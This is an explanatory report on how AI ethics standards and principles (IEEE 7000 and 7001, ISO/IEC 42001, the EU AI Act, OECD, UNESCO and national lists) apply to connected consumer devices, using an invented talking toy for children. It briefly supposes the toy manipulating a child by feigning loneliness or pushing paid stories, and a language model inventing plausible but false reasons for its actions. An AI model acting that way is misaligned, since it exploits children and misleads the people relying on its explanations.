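# AI ethics standards for connected consumer devices: what IEEE, ISO and national principles have achieved

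## What counts as an AI ethics standard for a consumer device?

AI ethics standards set out how organisations should build and run artificial intelligence so that it is fair to people, protects their privacy and stays under human control. They grew out of lists of principles that governments, companies and professional associations began publishing in the late 2010s. Since then, committees of engineers, officials and company experts have turned parts of those lists into formal standards, and the European Union has written parts into law. Nearly all of this material concerns AI in general, so a company that makes baby cameras works from much the same documents as a bank.

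In the strict sense, a standard is a document of requirements or guidance that the members of a recognised body have agreed. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A principle set is a published list of ethical aims, such as fairness and transparency, usually without tests or penalties. The difference matters to a device maker, even though everyday usage blurs it, because a principle set gives an auditor very little to check.

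### Devices, platforms and a talking toy

A connected device is a consumer product that exchanges data over a network, such as a smart speaker, television, camera, toy or wearable. Much of what it does happens on a consumer platform, which is the software and cloud service a company uses to run many devices or assistants. A voice assistant and its apps are one example. The company can change the platform without touching the device, so a speaker may behave quite differently two years after it was bought.

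The example here is an invented product, a talking toy for children of about five, with a microphone, a loudspeaker and a Wi-Fi connection. When a child speaks to it, the toy sends the recording to a server, where software turns the speech into text. A large language model, a program that generates text, writes a reply, and the toy reads it aloud. The toy's maker rents the model from another company and reaches it over the internet. Parents get an app where they can see past conversations, set a bedtime and buy extra stories.

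The toy's microphone sits in a bedroom and can pick up a quarrel in the hallway as easily as a question meant for the toy. The child did not choose the toy and cannot weigh up a privacy notice. An adult may not have chosen a device either, such as an elderly man whose daughter puts a camera in his kitchen. A visiting friend is a bystander whose parents never opened the app and may not know that the toy records.

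Speech recognition may fail more often for a child with a stammer or a strong regional accent, and an average accuracy figure will hide this. A toy can also manipulate a child. If it claims to be lonely when she puts it down, or brings up the extra stories at bedtime, it uses her attachment to keep her playing or to make her parents pay. The toy also depends on its maker's support, and will stop talking if the maker goes bankrupt or switches off the server. If only the updates stop, it will keep listening with its security holes unfixed.

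### From principle to law

An ethical aim can gain force in stages, from principle to voluntary standard to certification to law. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI that includes the principle that people should be aware when they are dealing with an AI system. Governments that endorse the recommendation face no penalty for falling short of it.

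The next level is the voluntary standard. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a transparency taxonomy that classifies the information people might need about an AI system. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists it among the major AI standards. The toy's maker may use all or part of the standard, or may not know it exists.

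ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, have obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). These certificates are for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A customer can ask to see such a certificate and make it a condition of a contract.

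The top level is law, which an authority can enforce. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to inform users that they are interacting with AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The OECD set out a similar aim in 2019, but the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can now act against a company that ignores the legal duty.

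An ethical aim can become law before there is a technical standard to support it. The AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, well over a year before the first European standard in support of the Act appeared. Many other aims have never gone beyond a statement of principle.

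### What an auditor looks at

Conformity assessment means any check that a standard's requirements have been met. The maker can do the check itself or pay an outside body to do it, and what the assessor examines depends on the kind of standard.

A process standard, such as IEEE 7000 (2021), sets out steps for developers to follow. Under IEEE 7000, a team studies where and by whom a system will be used, finds out which values matter to the people affected, and writes design requirements that protect those values. An auditor could assess the toy project from its files alone, by looking for notes of conversations with parents, a ranking of the values that came up, and the requirements that followed from them.

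A management-system standard applies to the organisation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, as CEPA summarises it, companies must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. An auditor asks who at the toy company is responsible for the language model's replies, reads the risk assessment, and checks how the company handled a past complaint. A certificate confirms that the company has such a system. CEPA points out that it does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or rule out misuse of Claude, and it would not guarantee what the toy tells a child either.

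A product standard sets properties that a tester can check on the device itself. For a connected toy, a tester could check whether a light comes on whenever the microphone transmits, or whether a recording that a parent deletes in the app is also deleted from the server. Device security already has standards of this kind. For example, EN 303 645 prohibits a default password shared by every unit of a consumer device. Cloud products are harder to test this way because the maker can replace the language model after a test, and the results may then no longer apply.

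### Accreditation and the presumption of conformity

ISO writes standards but leaves certification to private bodies. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust those bodies, because it is official recognition that they are competent. In the UK, the government has appointed the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the national accreditation body. In November 2025 BSI (2025), the British standards organisation, announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, though CEPA dates the accreditation to January 2026. The standard had by then been out for about two years, since December 2023, and any earlier certificate relied on another country's accreditation or had none.

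European product law gives special status to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission has requested from one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) and then cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. Their use is voluntary, and the Commission stresses that manufacturers may choose another technical solution to show that they comply.

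Makers who follow a harmonised standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must presume that they meet the legal duties the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A regulator who doubts the product has to show that it falls short, whereas otherwise the maker would have to show that it complies.

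The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a guide from the German commission that deals with standards for safety at work, warns that even a standard cited in the Official Journal may not cover every necessary aspect. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, for example, has a narrow scope. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, tied especially to the Act's Article 17 on providers of high-risk systems.

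According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The other standards the Commission had requested, including separate ones on accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight, were still in development that month, according to a later update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). So even if the toy fell under the high-risk rules, following EN 18286 would give its maker a presumption of conformity only for how the company manages quality, not for how well the toy understands children or resists hacking.

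### The bodies and their members

Standards bodies differ in who may vote. Robby Simpson, an engineer at General Electric's grid business who chaired IEEE's corporate advisory group, distinguishes voting by individuals, by nations and by "entities" such as companies, government agencies and campaign groups.

The standards association of IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, puts some drafts to a ballot of individual members and others to a ballot of member organisations, called an entity ballot. The *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* sets annual dues for individuals at $68 for IEEE members and $306 for non-members. Organisations pay from $4,200, the rate for small companies, universities and charities, up to $16,000 for corporations with more than $500 million in revenue. IEEE SA notes that each organisation has one vote, so a toy start-up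 has as much say in an entity ballot as a multinational, provided it can pay the dues and spare somebody for the meetings.

The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), both based in Geneva, are national bodies such as BSI for Britain and ANSI for the United States. IEC deals with electrical and electronic technology and ISO with most other sectors, but they work together on information technology. They set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat. An engineer at the toy company who wanted to work on an SC 42 draft would normally have to go through her national body. ISO lists IEEE, ETSI and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, among the committee's formal liaisons. The IEC committee that writes standards for audio and video equipment, such as televisions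 and speakers, can also see SC 42's documents.

BSI represents Britain when ISO members vote on a standard, and it also sells certification against standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC likewise bring together national bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Companies and other organisations join ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, directly. ETSI produced EN 303 645, the device security standard with the rule on default passwords.

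In July 2026 Portail Qualité counted 44 published standards from SC 42 and 48 in development, and 18 published and 35 in development from JTC 21. Some of the drafts are directly relevant to the toy's problems. SC 42 was working on a standard for "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices, and JTC 21 on one for managing bias. But none of the major titles that Portail Qualité lists for the two committees mentions a toy, a speaker or any other consumer device. Most are vocabularies, frameworks, measurement methods or guidance, so the maker has to work out alone how they apply to a microphone in a bedroom.

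### Four senses of uptake

When a company says it has taken up an AI ethics standard or principle, it may mean any of four things. Endorsement is a public statement of support, such as when the toy's maker signs a pledge on children and AI. Adoption goes further and means that the company decides to work by a particular standard and writes it into its procedures. Compliance means that the company does what the standard requires, whether or not anyone certifies it. The effect on the product is any resulting change in the toy or the service behind it, such as a shorter storage time for recordings, or replies without pleas for the child to stay.

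Adopting a standard, complying with it and changing the device can each happen without the others. A maker may adopt a standard and neglect half of its clauses. It may comply fully with a management-system standard without changing the toy it ships. It may also delete recordings after a day to save money on storage, without having endorsed any standard.

Evidence for one sense of "standard" therefore cannot stand in for evidence for another. Xinhua, citing the Commission, reported that by the end of July 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice meant to help them meet the AI Act's transparency rules. That figure measures endorsement. Finding out whether a signatory's chatbot tells people that it is a machine requires testing the chatbot.

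## What do the national and international principle sets say, and do they agree?

Hundreds of sets of AI principles now exist. The OECD's 2019 set and the 2021 set from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, carry the most diplomatic weight because governments adopted them jointly. National governments issued their own lists over the same years, with many of the same headings. A toy company selling in Australia, Japan and Britain will find fairness and transparency on all three lists, but the governments do not necessarily mean the same thing by those terms.

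### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI. They cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A second part advises governments on matters such as research funding and skills. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and civil society did preparatory work in four meetings before ministers adopted the text.

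The OECD calls its recommendations a political commitment and expects governments that sign up to do their best. The wording also gives companies discretion. They should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and explain what led to an output "where feasible and useful", but a toy maker, for example, decides what is meaningful to a parent and what is feasible.

Governments revised the text in 2023 and again in 2024. Two of the 2024 changes matter for the toy. If an AI system risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way, people should be able to override it, repair it or retire it safely. Companies should also manage risks with their suppliers, which for the toy would include the firm that rents out the language model. The revised text does not specify who should be able to switch the system off or how much the supplier must disclose. It mentions consumer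 protection only in the preamble and does not mention children.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, is much longer, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. It is also much more relevant to talking toys, because it covers AI in the "Internet of things", the effect of voice assistants on language, and toy robots, chatbots and companion robots for children. UNESCO says users should be able to tell easily whether they are interacting with a living being or with an AI that imitates a human or an animal, and should be able to refuse the interaction and ask for a human. It also calls for research on how long-term contact with AI affects children, and for attention to machines that mimic emotions.

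UNESCO assigns almost all of this to governments. It says member states should develop guidelines on robots for children, raise awareness and encourage research. If the toy company's government has not written such guidelines, the company has UNESCO's general principles and a list of concerns about products like its own, but no rule on how the toy should talk.

The two organisations also differ on whether to encourage the use of AI. The OECD wants to foster the adoption of trustworthy AI, while UNESCO offers societies a basis to "accept or reject" the technology. UNESCO opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour), and does not want it used where it does disproportionate damage to the environment. The OECD principles contain no such prohibitions.

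### The national lists

Some of the governments in the table have since passed AI laws, but their lists of principles are all voluntary or advisory.

| Text and date | Issuer | Legal status | Principles | Consumers, children, connected products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on AI, 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | OECD Council | Not binding; political commitment | Well-being; human rights, fairness and privacy; transparency; safety; accountability | Consumer protection in the preamble only |
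| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2021 | UNESCO General Conference | Voluntary | Proportionality; safety; fairness; sustainability; privacy; human oversight; transparency; responsibility; literacy; shared governance | All three |
| AI Ethics Principles, 2019 | Australia, industry department | Voluntary | Well-being; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency; contestability; accountability | None in the principles' titles |
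| Model AI Governance Framework, 2019, second edition 2020 | Singapore, data protection and media authorities | Voluntary | Explainable, transparent and fair decisions; human-centric AI | Consumers, in the guidance on communication |
| Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2019 | Japan, Cabinet Office council | Not binding | Human-centric AI; education; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; innovation | None in the principles' titles |
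| AI Ethics Standards, 2020 | South Korea, science ministry | Not binding | Human dignity; the public good; technology that serves its purpose; ten further requirements | None in the principles' titles |
| Governance Principles for New Generation AI, 2019 | China, expert committee under the science ministry | Not binding | Harmony; fairness; inclusion; privacy; security and control; shared responsibility; open cooperation; agile governance | None in the principles' titles |
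| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, 2021 | China, the same committee | Not binding | Human well-being; fairness; privacy and security; controllability; responsibility; ethical literacy | None in the principles' titles |
| AI regulation white paper, 2023 | United Kingdom, science and technology department | Not statutory; guidance to regulators | Safety; transparency; fairness; accountability; contestability and redress | Consumers, in the surrounding text |
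| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | United States, White House science office | Not binding; Biden administration policy | Safe and effective systems; protection from discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; human alternatives | Children, whose data count as sensitive |

Despite its title, the South Korean text is a principle set in the sense used here.

Governments differ partly in what they regard as an ethical matter. Japan includes fair competition and innovation. The American Blueprint includes a principle that people should be able to opt out of an automated system, where appropriate, and deal with a person instead. Australia and the UK both want people to be able to challenge an AI system's decision. Unusually, the UK wrote its list to guide existing regulators, so the toy's maker would have to wait for a regulator to explain what fairness means for toys.

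### Counting the overlap

Several research teams have collected principle sets and counted the themes that recur. The best-known count is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 84 documents by starting from four web pages that listed AI guidelines, running six Google searches and following references between documents, and they kept adding new texts until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged passages in the documents, producing 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted those 1,180 into eleven broad principles.

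Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents, followed by justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Freedom and autonomy appeared in 34, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Jobin and colleagues described the documents as converging on the top five principles but differing substantially on what those principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to carry them out.

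*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents. The team members divided the documents among themselves, and a single reviewer then rechecked them all to make the coding consistent. The team merged similar principles and kept a group separate only if it appeared more than ten times, which left 17 principles. They wrote the definitions by counting which strings of words recurred in the descriptions of each principle. Transparency was again the most common principle, and privacy appeared in 137 documents.

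In the larger sample, Corrêa and colleagues also found that 98% of the documents were soft law, meaning guidelines without legal obligations, and only 2% contained practical implementations. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* reported that very few of the documents valued children's rights. *Politics by Automatic Means* cites an inventory by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that listed 173 principle sets, including 115 recommendations, 44 voluntary commitments and 8 binding agreements.

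Both large counts now cover an earlier period. Almost two-thirds of the documents in the larger one date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were common. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* (Guy, Cox and colleagues, 2026) is a later count, covering 80 statements, current in May 2024, from 66 organisations. The team chose organisations that mattered in Britain, from eight sectors including health, law, universities and technology, and stayed close to each organisation's own wording. They found that the statements were fragmented, whereas earlier researchers had seen convergence.

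This does not prove that agreement broke down after 2019, since the newer study sampled differently and looked for differences between sectors. Guy and colleagues' more telling criticism is that the 2019 category of justice and fairness combined bias, equality, diversity, accessibility, redress, the right to challenge a decision and other issues. A document calling for cleaner training data and one calling for a right of appeal would both have counted towards the 68.

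### What the numbers leave out

A count of this kind measures how many documents mention a theme, but not how much each issuer cares about it or what the issuer would give up for it. It also gives a company's web page the same weight as a text negotiated by nearly 200 governments.

The documents are not independent of one another either. The 84 include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from IEEE. When an organisation repeats itself, it adds to the apparent consensus. Some organisations also adopt another body's text instead of writing their own. Guy and colleagues found, for example, that some law firms referred to a publication by Britain's competition authority.

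The samples are also geographically uneven. The United States and Britain issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 study, and its list of issuers includes no Chinese organisation. The researchers could include only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they warned that their sample might lean towards English. Corrêa and colleagues had 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China and one from Africa. They attributed this partly to their language limits and to not knowing where to look. The "global convergence" of 2019 was therefore mostly among rich countries, and agreement may have been wider or narrower elsewhere.

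Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an earlier tally, compared 22 guidelines issue by issue and found that only four covered certification of AI products. So even when issuers shared a principle, most did not propose certifying products against it, which matters more to device makers than the top five.

### One word, several demands

Transparency is the most common principle, but the documents disagree widely about what a company should disclose. Jobin and colleagues found calls to disclose source code, how data is used, a system's limits, the evidence for using it, who is responsible for it and how much money was invested. The measures a document recommends seem to depend partly on who issued it. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from companies. Companies also mentioned discrimination much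 less often than fairness or bias.

The documents also differed on who should be responsible. Some named developers, others designers, institutions or the industry as a whole. They even disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in a human-like way. UNESCO later rejected that idea, insisting that responsibility must always rest with people or legal entities.

"Human control" covers at least four demands. The OECD calls for a way to override or shut down a system that misbehaves. UNESCO wants a human to make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or the decision is a matter of life and death. The American Blueprint calls for a person whom users can deal with instead of the machine. China's 2021 norms include a right to stop interacting with AI at any time. A maker could satisfy one of these demands and fail the other three. For example, an emergency switch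 at the maker's headquarters would not let users stop interacting with the AI or reach a person.

Some principles also conflict. Jobin and colleagues noted in 2019 that developers may need larger and more varied collections of personal data to reduce bias, while privacy gives people the right to keep their data out. UNESCO acknowledges such tensions and tells those involved to assess each case in its context, respecting human rights and keeping any limits proportionate. This advice is sensible, but two careful companies could follow it and reach opposite decisions.

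### Individual rights and the public interest

The principle sets also differ in their priorities. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on AI governance in the EU, the United States, China and IEEE, starts from a contrast between liberal democracies that put individual liberties first and a Chinese model that puts the good of society first. The contrast is real, but the texts do not fit it neatly.

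Under China's 2021 norms, people who work on AI should respect human rights, give priority to the public interest and promote harmony between humans and machines. The norms do not define the public interest or set out a test for when it overrides an individual's claim. UNESCO starts from human rights and dignity, and allows limits on rights only if they have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The OECD says AI companies should respect values including individual autonomy and democratic values. Neither China's 2019 principles nor its 2021 norms include democratic values.

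Suppose an authority asks the toy's maker for children's recordings to study extremism in families. Under UNESCO's approach, the authority would have to show why it needs each child's recordings and why a less intrusive method would not do. Under the 2021 norms alone, the company would be expected to protect privacy but also to put the public interest first, which the authority would probably claim to represent. In practice, national law would decide the matter, but the principles influence what lawmakers and companies regard as a good reason.

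On other points, the Chinese text gives individuals more than the OECD does. It includes a right to choose whether to accept an AI service and to stop using it, whereas the OECD asks companies to make people aware that they are interacting with AI. China also joined the other members of UNESCO in adopting the 2021 Recommendation, including its passage against mass surveillance. Governments that support the same text can evidently still disagree about which of their own practices it covers.

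### Fairness and human control in the talking toy

To start with fairness, suppose the toy understands 95 out of 100 sentences from most children, but only 70 from children who stammer. The engineers have two possible updates. The first would change the figures to 93 and 85, which shrinks the gap from 25 points to 8 but makes the toy slightly worse for most children. The second would change them to 97 and 75, which improves the toy for everybody but leaves a gap of 22 points.

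UNESCO's text somewhat supports the first update, since it says companies should consider the needs of people with disabilities and make "all reasonable efforts" against discriminatory outcomes. It does not define an acceptable gap or settle whether making the toy worse for most children is reasonable. A company could defend either update under the British principle that AI should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes. For both updates, the engineers would also need recordings of children who stammer, whose parents may not want to provide them and have good privacy reasons to refuse.

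To apply the principle of human control, a toy's maker has to decide who should have that control. A five-year-old can press a button to end the conversation, but she cannot judge whether the toy is manipulating her. Her parents can judge better, but reading every conversation in the app would reduce her privacy, and they would usually see a harmful reply only after she had heard it. The company's staff could check conversations as they happen, but strangers would then be listening in a child's bedroom.

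The texts do not specify which of the people affected by a connected toy should be able to control it. A company could meet the OECD's call for a way to override a harmful system by putting a switch in its own office. UNESCO would let the user refuse the toy and ask for human intervention, but it does not specify who should respond to a request made at eight in the evening. A visiting friend whose voice the toy picks up is hardly a user, so her parents might have to ask the other family to put the toy away.

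### What the international texts have achieved

Both texts have won wide support from governments. All 193 member states adopted UNESCO's Recommendation, according to the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave at the end of 2026. The OECD's text had 47 adherents by May 2024, including the EU and several countries outside the organisation. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, also welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's text. Welcoming principles is a weaker step than adhering to them, but it spread the OECD's wording well beyond its own members.

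The OECD's most concrete success is its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. The US Congress used nearly the same wording in its National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs and made clear that objectives could be implicit. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, closely follow the new version. The change matters for the toy because a bedtime story is plainly content, but whether it counted as a prediction, recommendation or decision was debatable.

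With a shared definition, a company doesn't have to argue in each place about whether its product contains AI, but its duties are not necessarily the same everywhere. Lawmakers copied the definition much more closely than any of the five principles, probably because they can agree on what a machine does without agreeing on what its maker owes children.

UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding, but member states must report on what they have done, at intervals set by the General Conference, according to the Polish National Commission for UNESCO. UNESCO also committed to developing methods for assessing a country's readiness and the ethical impact of AI systems. The OECD runs a public database of AI policies, which by 2022 held more than 700 initiatives from about 60 countries and territories and the EU.

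In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) assessed the first five years of its Recommendation and concluded that adherents were implementing it and that it was a useful reference for national policy. The OECD was assessing its own work, and the evidence concerns endorsement and policymaking by states. A government can list a strategy, a committee and a training programme without checking any speakers or toys. The next OECD report is due by May 2029, and later reports may be up to ten years apart.

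## What do the IEEE standards ask of a device maker, and who uses them?

Unlike most organizations that issue AI principles, IEEE has also turned its principles into standards, and it runs a certification scheme for AI products. In theory, a company could start from IEEE's list of ethical aims, follow an IEEE procedure while designing its product, and then earn an IEEE certification mark. The published examples come from an energy supplier, a logistics firm and a few software projects, and none involves a connected device.

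### From a book of principles to numbered standards

IEEE lists its aims in *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition came out in 2019 after two public drafts. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018) describes the second draft as a discussion document by 13 committees, on subjects ranging from personal data to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. The first edition has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Critics objected to the Western slant of the early work.

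IEEE began writing standards before the book was finished. It opened projects on ethical design, transparency and privacy in 2016 and several more in 2017, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). Each project covers one concern and has a number in the 7000s, with a P in front while the text is still a draft. In Electronic Specifier's *How do you standardise AI ethics?*, Patrick Murray of the IEEE Standards Association said the suite has since grown to 14 standards. Some are of little use to a toy company, such as IEEE 7005, which covers employers' data on their staff.

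### IEEE 7000, step by step

IEEE 7000 is the general method. IEEE approved it in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted the same text in November 2022 as 24748-7000. It went through their committee for software and systems engineering, not SC 42, their committee on AI. The standard is for organisations of every size and all kinds of products, with or without AI (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives the fullest short account of how its five processes work. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so the account is well informed but hardly neutral.

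In the first process, the team explores the context of use. It writes a "concept of operations", a rough description of the system, its data flows, the other systems it connects to and the places where people will use it. The team then lists everyone the system could affect, including people who will never use it. Spiekermann and Winkler, in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, tried the method on a start-up that offered medical consultations by video. They named 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam and young doctors who weren't well known enough to earn the ratings the service used for its recommendations. A list for the talking toy would include the visiting friend and the people arguing in the hallway.

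The company should also examine its suppliers at this stage, because a partner's failure can harm users even if the company has been careful. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend checking whether the company can access the parts of the partner's system that its product depends on. The toy's maker would have to ask the firm that rents out the language model for this access, and the firm might well refuse. By the end of this process, the files should contain the concept of operations, the list of stakeholders and an analysis of how much control the company has over each supplier.

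In the second process, the team and representatives of the stakeholders look for the values at stake. They answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy:

- What good and harm would follow if very many people used the system? (utilitarianism)
- What would long use do to the character of the people affected? (virtue ethics)
- Which values does the team consider so important that society must keep them? (duty ethics)

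If the product is meant for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. Spiekermann and Winkler illustrate the need with two voice assistants. In 2017, when a user told Amazon's Alexa that she was sad, it replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle her, while the Russian company Yandex's assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. Children may grow up with an assistant that conveys closeness or one that conveys toughness. The toy's engineers must likewise decide how it should answer a child who says that she is lonely.

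In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each this way, and students who examined the medical service listed 54 possible harms and 63 benefits. The team groups the values under "core values", such as privacy, and attaches the specific qualities that people mentioned, such as a ban on selling recordings. It then draws on law and philosophy to add what people missed, because a parent may worry about the sale of recordings without thinking of a right to correct them.

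Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the groups of values against seven criteria. They have to agree, for example, that the system is good for society, that the company does not use people merely as a means, and that its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also have to consider existing ethical guidelines, and they record the result as a ranked set of core values, each with its qualities.

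Spiekermann and Winkler do not want teams to begin with a ready-made list of principles, because it may narrow what they notice. They describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. The group that had read a list of principles named privacy as the main issue. The other group, which had read no list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, named helpfulness. This is weak evidence against lists, because the visit could equally explain the difference. The worry is still reasonable. A toy company that starts from the OECD's five principles will certainly think of privacy, but it may never ask what happens when a toy tells a five-year-old that it misses her.

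The third process turns each value into an "ethical value requirement", which the team records in a Value Register. In Spiekermann and Winkler's example, users should be able to consent easily to the processing of their data, with information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand. For the toy, the team might require that it end the conversation within one reply after a child says goodnight and never describe itself as sad or lonely, which a tester could check. Other requirements concern the organisation. For example, a shop whose app has a button for summoning help needs enough staff to answer the calls.

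In the fourth process, risk-based design, the team lists the threats to each requirement and designs a control for each threat. The toy's rule about goodnights could fail if the supplier replaced the language model and the new one began to plead, so a suitable control would be to repeat a set of bedtime conversations after every update. For riskier systems, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and records the risk that remains. The Value Register links all the entries by number, so a reader can trace a control in the software back to the parent who raised the concern.

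The fifth process, transparency management, guides the company in telling stakeholders how it has dealt with ethical concerns in the system, according to a summary by Hong, a law student writing for a Canadian legal blog. An annex to the standard describes a "Case for Ethics", a document that gives the argument and evidence that a system is ethically acceptable.

These files give an auditor extensive records to review, but IEEE 7000 does not set a minimum outcome that a product must meet. The standard offers no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, and ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that following an IEEE standard does not establish compliance with the law. A company could complete all five processes and still sell a toy that pleads with children to stay, if nobody in the workshops raised the problem or executives gave it low priority.

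### What the method has changed in practice

The published cases contain more about workshops than about changes to products. For the medical start-up, the most concrete consequence was in the choice of supplier. Customers normally have little influence over off-the-shelf cloud storage, so the start-up needed to find an unusually open provider to give patients enough privacy. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the analysis was limited because the start-up had settled its business purpose before the analysis began, and its managers were not very willing to change it.

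The largest claim concerns Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people, whose chief technology officer told Spiekermann in a 2021 interview that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. This is one executive's estimate, given to the method's leading advocate, and the article does not list the features that changed. Spiekermann and Winkler also write that their method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. That figure comes from three case studies and is based on the harms people thought of. It is useful at the design stage, but it does not show that any product became less harmful.

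More recently, msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, applied IEEE 7000 to business software with an AI assistant for the country's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering credits the workshops with revealing risks early and winning the trust of the client's works council. She does not name any feature that the team added, dropped or redesigned.

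WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* adds that BMW has successfully tested the standard and that the City of Vienna included it in its 2023 strategy, but it doesn't describe a product for either. WU Vienna is Spiekermann's own university, so nearly all the evidence comes from people who developed the method or sell services based on it, and most of it comes from Austria. It shows that a handful of organisations have adopted the standard. Other companies may use it without telling anyone, since it is voluntary and free to read.

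### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, deals only with transparency and comes closer to providing a test. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft covers any system that can make decisions itself, including robot toys and chatbots. Information counts as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it.

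The draft identifies five groups with an interest in such information: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A product gets a separate score for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to a maximum of 5. Each level describes a property, and the assessor only has to decide whether the product demonstrably has it.

Winfield and colleagues give shortened definitions for two of the groups, as they apply to robots. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE later ratified the draft. The final wording may differ in places.

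| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
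| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users are independent, so a maker may offer the simulation without the manual.

At level 1 for users, a smart speaker would come with a clear explanation of when it starts listening and what it does with a command. At level 4, its owner could ask what it would do if it heard a smoke alarm. When the group wrote the draft, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. They look easier now, because any speaker with a language model can produce a fluent answer to "why did you do that?". But the model may generate a plausible reason unrelated to what happened. An assessor who checked only that the function existed would pass the speaker,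 even though such an answer would not meet the draft's definition of transparency.

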